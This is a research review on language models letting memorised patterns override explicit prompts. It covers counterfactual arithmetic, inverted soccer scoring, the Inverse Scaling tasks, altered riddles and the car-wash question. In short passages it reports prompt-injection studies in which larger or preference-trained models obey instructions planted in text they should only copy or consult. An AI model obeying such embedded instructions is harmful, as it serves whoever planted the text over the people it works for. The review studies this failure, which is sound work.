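Some of the skill carries over to the changed rules. The test contained only sums with different answers in the two bases, so GPT-4 could not have reached 38.6% in base 9 by adding in base 10. The models that did best under the usual rules generally also did best under the changed ones. GPT-4 was also more accurate in altered guitar tunings on the chords it got right more often in the usual tuning. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a scale, with the models somewhere in between.

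These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because complicated chords are hard in any tuning. There are also exceptions, such as PaLM-2, which placed objects correctly in 84% of rooms with the usual compass and 91% with the compass rotated by 180 degrees. The same rotation reduced GPT-4 to 9%.

Longer sums give a better idea of what does not carry over from base 10 to other bases. When the numbers being added went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, because a memorised answer is no harder to recall when the sum is longer. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have memorised whole sums. More likely, it was trained on the single-column steps in base 10 so often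 that it could repeat them with few errors.

### Unusual bases on later models

The 2023 scores are from models that their makers have since replaced. Tests of newer models closely resemble the original experiment but use different tasks or measures.

The effect of the number base has disappeared on some simple problems. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, a 2025 study of number puzzles, included a small experiment that varied the base. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solved every puzzle regardless of the base.

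*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) reused the 2023 arithmetic items with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five other models. On the final answers, GPT-5 had an F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, of 82.7, and Gemini had 65.4. On programs with changed conventions, they scored 71.5 and 49.4. The models also had to reason from a supplied diagram of causes and effects, which may have lowered their scores. The scores are therefore not comparable with GPT-4's accuracies, and they don't show how much the change of base hurt performance.

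*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. The models added and multiplied numbers of up to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems, the worst result among the four combinations of operation and base.

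Models sometimes had the skill despite low accuracy. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. It never succeeded at multiplying numbers of seven or more digits in base 7. Liu and colleagues were studying repeated attempts, so their results do not distinguish a base-10 habit from lack of practice. Their largest model has 120 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may do much better.

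Tests that use long sums need a base-10 comparison, because models make mistakes on these even in base 10. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked frontier models to add ordinary numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could run code.

### Soccer with inverted scoring

Absurd World, the soccer shootout test that Albright and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids much of the argument about difficulty because each team takes only five shots and every version requires only counting them. The researchers divide the game into symbols (the ball, the net, the prize), actions (hitting or missing) and rules (who wins), and change one or two of these at a time.

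They tested 14 models, several of which were old by then:

- Two reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B.
- Five cheaper models without a reasoning mode: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 72B.
- Seven more expensive ones, also without a reasoning mode: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B, Euryale 70B, Skyfall 36B and Gemma 2 27B.

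This grouping follows the study. "Expensive" here means at least 50 cents per million tokens of input, so the group includes none of the leading models of 2026. Each model judged 100 games under each set of rules. The table gives the average scores, first without examples and then with three solved games in the prompt:

| Rule | 12 non-reasoning models | With examples | 2 reasoning models | With examples |
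|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 95.8% | 82.2% | 100% | 99.0% |
| A hit earns an ice cream | 96.6% | 82.7% | 100% | 95.0% |
| The lowest score wins | 92.7% | 81.0% | 100% | 94.5% |
| A miss earns the point | 89.2% | 75.6% | 100% | 91.0% |
| A miss earns the point, and teams shoot the net at the ball | 88.7% | 73.0% | 100% | 92.0% |

The models did as well with ice creams as with points, so strangeness alone did not reduce their accuracy. Their accuracy fell when the new rule reversed the outcome that ordinary soccer would give. A bias towards familiar scoring would produce this pattern, although chance may account for some of the errors.

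A model that ignored the inverted scoring would still be right whenever the teams drew. With five shots each and an even chance of hitting, that happens in about 25% of games. Without examples, all the models did better than this, so none simply kept to the usual scoring. Losses varied widely around the average. Gemma 2 27B, a small model from 2024, fell from 81% to 48% and accounts for about two-fifths of the total loss, while five of the 12 non-reasoning models lost at most one percentage point.

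The reasoning models made no mistakes in 1,400 games across all seven sets of rules. This is strong evidence that a reasoning mode can be enough for a model to follow a changed rule when the task is this short. But the study tested only two reasoning models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it counts as a non-reasoning model, also had a perfect score.

Results were worse with examples, although examples had helped GPT-4 with number bases. This is probably partly because Albright and colleagues took both the examples and the new question from the half of the games that models had found hardest, so the test with examples was also harder. The non-reasoning models lost about 14 points under both ordinary and inverted scoring, which suggests that the drop had little to do with the changed rule.

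The reasoning models made no mistakes on any of the games without examples, but when given examples they lost 1 point under ordinary scoring and 9 under inverted scoring. Harder games therefore don't explain the losses. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this way of presenting examples, but say they do not know the cause.

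## Famous phrases, redefined symbols and model size

Making a model larger could reduce override or increase it, because larger models follow instructions better but also memorize common phrases better. In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks that show inverse scaling, where models get worse as developers train them with more computing power.

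Entrants submitted 99 tasks over two rounds, and 11 won. All 11 received the lowest award, $5,000, largely because the organisers wanted stronger evidence that the failures would matter in practice.

The organisers measured scale by the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, which they estimated for many models as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training the contest models took from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Parameter count alone would be a worse measure of scale, because developers also vary the amount of training text. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has only 70 billion. Each took about 5 × 10^23 operations to train, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text.

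Entrants had to show inverse scaling on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the organisers then repeated the tests on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so the trends are unlikely to be quirks of GPT-3. But because the contest rewarded inverse scaling, its results can't show how common it is.

### Three tasks with a strong prior

McKenzie and colleagues put four of the winning tasks in a "strong prior" group, in which the prompt contradicts something the model learned in pretraining. Three of the four directly test whether what the model learned overrides the prompt's instructions.

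In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The familiar ending is "fonder".

In Resisting Correction, the prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, two examples of sentences copied correctly, and then a sentence with an error, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The model should copy "prios" rather than correct it to "priors".

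In Redefine, a typical prompt sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit, which is now 4 instead of 3. Other prompts define a sum such as 5 + 15 as text, so its first digit is 5 instead of 2.

The models did not write out answers to these questions. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two options and counted an item as correct if the requested one was more probable, so guessing would give 50%. The results cover GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, an unreleased Anthropic series, Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM:

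| Task | Results by model family | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Most families get steadily worse with size. OPT and PaLM improve slightly at the largest sizes but still end below 50%. | Below 50%, and worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Resisting Correction | Larger models fail more often. OPT, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla show signs of recovery, but only Chinchilla's largest model beats its smallest. | No accuracy reported; in one example it fixed the spelling error |
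| Redefine | Scores are noisy, but the largest model in every family does worse than the smallest. All families start above 50%, and over half end at or below it. | None reported |

Memo Trap provides the strongest evidence of override, because so many large models chose the familiar ending more often than not. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a model might choose "fonder" as the start of a longer ending, such as "fonder but the suitcase heavy". A full stop after each option, as in their published example, rules this out.

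### A larger model and better prompts

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly five times as many as any model in the contest. With the original prompts, the tasks divided as follows:

- PaLM improved steadily with size on one task, simple algebra after a run of examples with the same answer.
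- On six tasks it got worse and then better, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. These were Memo Trap, Resisting Correction, negated questions, rounding to significant figures, a form of logical deduction, and judging whether a bet was wise.
- Four tasks still showed inverse scaling. They were Redefine, Prompt Injection, breaking a repeated pattern, and choosing the more useful piece of new information.

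Two of the four strong-prior tasks therefore recovered and two did not. Wei and colleagues also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, with and without written reasoning. These are PaLM's accuracies on the three tasks:

| Task and prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, original prompt | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap, one example | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
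| Memo Trap, example with reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Resisting Correction, original prompt | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Resisting Correction, one example | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Resisting Correction, example with reasoning | 0.8% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Redefine, original prompt | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine, one example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
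| Redefine, example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

The recovery on Memo Trap is modest. With the original prompt, the largest model still did worse than both the smallest model and guessing. On Resisting Correction, even the weakest PaLM model copied the error as instructed in nearly three cases out of four.

The curves also don't isolate the effect of parameter count, because Google trained the smallest PaLM model on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. The steepest falls on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction come between the two smallest models, where both parameters and training text increased.

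Adding one solved example raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 points on Redefine and by 16 to 18 points on the other two tasks. The gain on Resisting Correction may be partly because the example made the request clearer. The sentences in the original prompt contain no errors, so they are consistent with both copying exactly and writing correct English, whereas the added example includes a copied error.

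The scores with reasoning are not directly comparable with the others, because the models had to write answers that matched the correct ones exactly. The smallest model's scores probably collapsed because it could not reason in writing. Wei and colleagues also tested the largest model on the same example without the reasoning. Compared with that test, reasoning added about 17 points on Memo Trap and 6 on Redefine.

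In Prompt Injection, the fourth strong-prior task, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and the last sentence contains an instruction. Unlike the other tasks, it is scored by loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct continuation a lower probability. PaLM's loss was 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7 from the smallest model to the largest. Wei and colleagues call this inverse scaling, although the largest model did better than the second largest, and with only four sizes a single result can change how a curve is labelled.

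### Why the curve can change direction

A simple explanation for these results is that training strengthens both the influence of the prompt and the memory of common text. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of its training data. As in the earlier calculation for rot-13 and rot-2, the log-odds of the requested answer equal the prompt's influence towards that answer minus memory's influence towards the familiar one.

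Suppose that the pull of a famous phrase is 0.5 in a small model, 2.5 in a medium one and 4.5 in a large one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The shape of the curve then depends on how quickly the push from the prompt grows:

| Curve | Push from the prompt (small, medium, large) | Probability of the requested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 62%, 27%, 8% |
| U-shaped | 1.0, 1.5, 6.0 | 62%, 27%, 82% |
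| Rising | 1.0, 4.0, 7.0 | 62%, 82%, 92% |

The prompt has more influence on larger models in every row, even the one where the probability falls to 8%. A curve may therefore fall only because larger models' memory of the phrase has improved faster than their use of instructions, so the fall doesn't show that they are worse at using instructions. A falling curve can also turn upwards at larger sizes, so results from small models don't reliably predict those from much larger ones.

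Wei and colleagues suggest a related explanation, which is that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as reciting the famous quote. Small models can do neither the intended task nor the distractor, so they guess. Medium models do the distractor task, and large models can ignore it. This fits Memo Trap, where the smallest PaLM model scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give. It fits Resisting Correction and Redefine less well, because the same model scored 92.6% and 71.5% there. A small model may do well on these tasks because it can copy the answer from the prompt and its competing memory is still weak.

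Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how both tendencies change with size. They used Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", and the researchers put a few words in front. Then they measured how much those words raised the model's logit, or raw score, for a wrong answer they contained:

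| Words in front | Wrong answer | Rise in its score, smallest model | Rise in its score, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word, such as "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 |
| A false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |

Larger models were more likely to copy a meaningless word, but a statement that contradicted a known fact influenced them less. Pythia, a second family of models, showed the same two trends. Resistance to false statements is useful when a web page is wrong, but it could also make a model less likely to use 462 as the value of π in a puzzle that redefines it. None of the prompts included an instruction to accept the false statement, so the experiment does not measure whether pretraining overrides explicit instructions.

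A model's tendency to follow the prompt over its pretraining can also change within a single training run. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested snapshots of eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Accuracy on Memo Trap fell with both size and further training, and the larger models declined faster. Accuracy on Resisting Correction generally rose with size and training, but the largest model got worse late in training. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar late decline in Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on Redefine had no clear trend across the eight models, although the two largest seemed to get worse as training continued.

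These differences suggest that the strong-prior tasks have different turning points. One possible reason is that famous quotes appear many times in almost the same words, so even a fairly small model memorizes them, while correcting an arbitrary typo requires broader knowledge of what people normally write. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Size and instruction training

Every purely pretrained family in the contest scored lower on Memo Trap at its largest size than at its smallest, so instruction training cannot be the original cause of that failure. Two further-trained series declined more steeply on Resisting Correction, which suggests that such training can make these failures worse. One was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finetuned on model-written text that people rated highly, and the other was a version of Anthropic's series trained with rewards based on human preferences.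 These two series also included the models with the worst losses on Prompt Injection. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model more ready to follow instructions is more likely to obey the wrong one in that task.

The effect was not always harmful. On the task of breaking a repeated pattern, nearly all the larger models scored zero. The exceptions were the finetuned GPT-3 models and two versions of GPT-4, one with extra training on human preferences and one apparently without. The extra training did not solve Memo Trap, where both versions of GPT-4 still scored below 50%.

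These were early forms of instruction training, and little can be concluded from them about today's methods. Anthropic had also trained its assistant models on dialogue, but in the contest they received plain text, which may have affected their scores.

Some inverse scaling in more recent models is largely unrelated to familiar text. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models could ignore text that looked like an instruction but was only part of their reference material. With reasoning mode off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. As in Prompt Injection, the larger models failed by responding to an instruction they should have ignored. A decline in performance with model size is therefore not enough to show that pretraining frequency overrode the instructions.

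### Results since the contest

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to Redefine. It gives new values to 15 constants and to common units of measurement, for example by setting π to 4.5, 500 or −10, or by swapping it with another constant. Larger models were less likely than smaller ones to decline to answer, and they used the memorised values more often. Changing the prompt affected how often this happened but did not prevent it.

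Some of the harder questions in this test may have two defensible answers. One such question is about the Earth's surface area after π is given a new value. A model that ignores the new value gives the familiar answer, but so would a person who reasons that the Earth has not changed. The simpler questions, such as π multiplied by 3, avoid this problem.

Redefinitions leave less room for interpretation in programming, because a line of code settles what each name means. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) used Python programs that begin by swapping two built-in functions, such as "len", which gives the length of a list, and "print". After the swap, a program must call "print" to get a length. Models preferred the usual but now incorrect code, and larger models did worse.

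In models that also take images, the effect of size varies by family. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested models on software diagrams whose arrows contradict what the labels suggest. On one set of diagrams, larger Qwen3 models did better but larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. On another, most of the larger open models scored below the 2-billion-parameter version. *On the Limits of Scale*, a broader comparison from October 2026, found that smaller models beat larger ones in only a minority of cases. Those cases included many tasks with no familiar answer to resist, so not all of them are examples of override.

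*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain the most recent published results on the original three tasks. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, varying the length of the models' reasoning rather than their size. More reasoning mostly helped or made little difference, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it.

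The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on these tasks, so it is unknown whether they still fail them. Even good scores would not show how much size contributes, because the models' makers do not disclose their parameter counts. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) excluded proprietary models for this reason.

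## Riddles and puzzles with one detail changed

Web pages that print a well-known riddle usually print its solution too, so pretraining makes a model more likely to produce both after seeing the opening words. If a user changes one detail, nearly all of the text still matches the original, and that detail has to outweigh everything else that points to the old solution.

Fascendini and colleagues use a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This seems impossible because he should be leaving on Monday, but Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation, though the riddle still ends with the question of how this is possible. A model that brings up the horse is answering the original riddle.

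### Models and people on the same riddles

The researchers took their 30 riddles from the internet. Nine models answered each riddle and its altered version ten times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The paper reports that no model used a reasoning mode. In a parallel experiment, 100 adults at Princeton University each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

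| Who answered | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Looked for a trick in altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 3.4% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% |

(The figures for single models are statistical estimates that allow for differences between riddles.)

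People did better on the altered riddles and models did better on the genuine ones. The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy to answer as written. They are weaker evidence that people can resist a solution they remember, because few participants knew the riddles and the researchers excluded answers from those who did (eight of 600). Someone who knows the cowboy riddle well might also answer "the horse". Participants also saw genuine and altered riddles together, which may have hinted that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each one alone.

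To test whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each genuine riddle's words and asked them to continue it word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot because 20% often left it unclear which riddle was meant, and 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, the most of any model. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", whose answer is an echo.

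A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. For a riddle that a model would otherwise get right half the time, this raises accuracy to about 59% on the original and lowers it to about 43% on the altered version. The result is a correlation, but general ability can't easily explain it, since a more able model should do better on both.

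Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved about 90% of the altered versions, while the other eight models averaged about 46%. A model can therefore know the original riddle without repeating its solution. The researchers did not establish why Gemini did better. They switched off reasoning mode only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on default settings, so some hidden reasoning may have helped. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, run the same way, scored only 48.3% on the altered riddles.

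### Could the altered riddle be a misquotation?

A reader who knows the cowboy riddle might assume that "Monday" is a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people type some version of it, of whom 990 want the famous riddle and 10 want the Monday version. If 1% of the 990 misremember the ending as "Monday", about half of the people who type the Monday version meant the famous riddle. Answering with the horse would then be a reasonable guess about what the user wanted.

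How good this objection is depends on the wording. These are five of the altered riddles:

| Altered wording | Old solution | Could it be a misquotation? |
|---|---|---|
| The cowboy leaves on Monday | The horse's name is Sunday | Easily. One word differs, and the old solution still fits. |
| "When is the end of Christmas?" in place of "what" | The letter S | Easily. One short word differs. |
| "Hands she has but does hold" | A doll, which "does not hold" | Easily. Without "not", the word "but" makes no sense, so the line looks garbled. |
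| Three girls share three umbrellas on a rainy walk | It isn't raining | Hardly. The text says that it is raining. |
| A driver sees a black dog at night under working street lights | It is daytime | Hardly. The text says that it is night, and the lights work. |

The cowboy riddle illustrates override well but is poor evidence for it, because a cowboy can ride in on a horse named Sunday and ride out on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues accept that answer in their main scoring. The umbrella and dog riddles are much better evidence, because the changes are larger and the old solution contradicts the text. A fair test of the objection would score riddles that still allow the old solution separately from those that rule it out.

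A careful reader who suspected a misquotation would probably mention it, for example by answering the question as written and adding that the famous version ends differently. The experiment discouraged this, because the prompt required a single answer and the researchers excluded responses with more than one as ambiguous. Fascendini and colleagues discuss the related objection that looking for a trick is statistically sensible because riddles on the web nearly always contain one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular riddle needs a trick. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open what a model should do if it checks and concludes that the user made a typing error.

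The strongest answer to the misquotation objection comes from a puzzle in which Jang and colleagues included the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". Someone misquoting the famous puzzle would not write that sentence, yet a model dismissed it as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Another method is to add a choice that the original did not contain. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and turned 43 of the more open-ended ones into closed questions. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The original question was how the dog did it, and the familiar answer is that the river was frozen. In the closed version, the model chooses which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A user who had misremembered the old riddle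 would not include the second option, so the change is probably intentional.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. All four recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time.

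This failure resembles the riddle failures because a familiar pattern (short distances are for walking) produces the wrong answer. But the question never says that the car has to be at the car wash, so a model that says "walk" has missed an unstated requirement rather than overridden an explicit instruction. The question also has no famous original that the user could have been misquoting.

Li and colleagues measured how distance and the hidden requirement affect the answer. They took seven open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly, and made each answer at once with a single word. The score was

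s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed on arrival.

If a model treated the car's presence as essential, its car-wash score would be negative at every distance. A line showing the score against distance would be flat and below zero, however the coffee-shop line behaved. No model produced such a line. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car-wash line simply ran lower:

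car-wash score ≈ coffee-shop score + shift

The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. Here are three of them:

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

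Qwen3-4B had by far the largest shift of the three but still recommended walking, because its preference for walking short distances was larger than the shift. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to choose driving for the original question, with a fairly small shift. It had little preference for walking even when the trip was for coffee. If it had started from Qwen3-32B's 8.4, a shift of −2.5 would have left it at 5.9, strongly in favour of walking.

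"Roughly constant" overstates how steady some of these shifts are. For Qwen3-8B, the two lines are 8.8 apart at 10 metres but 4.9 apart on average. Forcing an immediate answer also produces some odd results. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would presumably not recommend if it could reason before answering. The similar shapes of the lines are good evidence that distance still influences the answer when it should be irrelevant, but weaker evidence of what these models would advise in an ordinary conversation.

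### Why one correct answer is not enough

A model that says "drive" whenever anyone asks whether to walk or drive would answer the car-wash question and every similar question correctly. It would also tell a user to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash, even though walking is fine.

A paired test includes both questions. Li and colleagues call the version in which the hidden requirement applies "active" and the version in which it does not "removed". If p_A is the probability that a model chooses the cautious action in the active version, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action in the removed version, then its selectivity is

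S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 1 for a model that is cautious exactly when it needs to be, and 0 for one that ignores the requirement. Accuracy over both versions, counted equally, is (1 + S)/2. The first three rows below are invented models, and the rest come from CORE-100, the researchers' set of 100 paired scenarios:

| Model | p_A, which is also its unpaired score | p_R | Selectivity | Accuracy over both versions |
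|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Never cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Perfectly selective | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 93.3% |

On unpaired questions, the model that is always cautious gets a perfect score, higher than the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 also gets a perfect unpaired score, but it falls to fourth of ten models when the versions with the reason for caution removed are counted too. All ten models chose the cautious action without a reason more often than they missed a real reason for it, so unpaired scoring overstated how well they all did.

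The comparison depends on the two versions being nearly identical. In one CORE-100 pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action in each version and that action differed between the two. The human scores in the table come from these same judgments, so they are probably somewhat too high. One error is also more serious than the other, because someone who drives when they could have carried the lamp wastes a little petrol, while someone who tries to carry the couch may be unable to.

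The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), an earlier and broader set by the same researchers, shows which kinds of requirement models miss most. On its 500 prompts, 14 models averaged 84.2% when a hidden requirement applied. They did worst when some object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, scoring 61.5%, compared with 82 to 93% for other kinds of requirement. CORE-100 shows the same weakness. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of these cases there, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors. HOB is less useful for measuring selectivity, because its paired prompts usually differ in much more than the requirement. Of 100 pairs the researchers checked, only four met the standard they later set for CORE-100.

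The same subtraction works for riddles. People looked for a trick in 63.3% of genuine riddles and 11.6% of altered ones, a difference of about 52 percentage points. The difference was about 33 points for the average model, 20 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The measure is rough because a few genuine riddles have literal answers, but it separates two models that look almost identical on the genuine riddles alone.

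### When the prompt states the requirement

Li and colleagues also tested making the hidden requirement explicit by adding a clause to each active scenario, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Any clause about the couch can draw attention to it, so in another version they added an irrelevant one of similar length, about the couch's light gray fabric cover.

The irrelevant clause made almost no difference. The relevant clause raised accuracy most for the models that had missed the requirement most often, taking Llama 4 Scout from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B from 87% to 98%. With the requirement stated, all ten models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. Most of the remaining car-wash problem in these models is therefore a failure to infer the requirement, and is little evidence of whether they would disobey it. However, no version of the experiment states that the couch is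 light, so it doesn't test how far the models would follow a stated fact that favored the opposite choice.

Giving a model the facts it needs to infer the requirement may help much less. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never recommended driving when given only the question. It recommended driving in 30% of trials when the prompt said that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, and in 85% when it had to describe the situation and the task before answering. In the successful trials, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash.

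Whether a model answers before or after it reasons can also matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, put the same instructions inside a much longer prompt that also encouraged the model to lead with specifics. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and only then explained, correctly, why the car had to be there.

Both of Jo's experiments used a single question whose correct answer was always "drive", so a prompt that improved the model's reasoning would have produced the same scores as one that merely made it favour driving. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models with CORE-100. Only one of the 12 combinations, asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps, clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Another prompt, which told models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable,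 cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 because the model now behaved as if the requirement always applied. An unpaired test would have missed this drop because the model's accuracy on the active versions was almost unchanged.

### Altered puzzles without matched controls

Many collections of altered puzzles lack a closely matched control for each item. A low score can then mean that the model repeated the original puzzle's solution, that the altered puzzle was harder or ambiguous, or that the researchers chose items on which models fail.

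Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) show why a good control is useful in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One of their 97 puzzles starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and the answer is no. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving all the chameleons maroon. As a control, they wrote a version about football fans with the same structure but different wording and numbers.

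On the 64 puzzles that had such a control, nine models averaged 68% on the originals, 52% on the simplified versions and 62% on the reworded ones. Every model scored higher on the reworded versions than on the simplified ones. The models could therefore solve some of the simplified problems, and resemblance to a famous puzzle lowered their scores by about 11 percentage points. The control does not settle the misquotation objection, because a model that "corrected" 15 back to 13 would produce the same gap.

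Without a reworded version, the models' explanations can still provide evidence. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the simplified chameleon puzzle, but it used the elaborate argument from the original and never mentioned the simple pairing. Four annotators looked for such leftover reasoning in solutions to all 97 simplified puzzles. They found it in 38 of o1's solutions, including six with correct answers, which a measure of accuracy alone would have missed.

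Scores from less controlled collections are harder to interpret. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, while leading models solved almost all of the originals. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found that changing one phrase in an elementary-school problem could reduce the performance of top models of the time by 60%. Comparisons with the originals rule out a general weakness at puzzles, but an altered problem may need a different skill, such as noticing that a question has no solution. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested models on 100 brainteasers without matched partners, and the best model averaged 80.3%. A model that treated every question as a trick could do well on many such brainteasers for the wrong reason.

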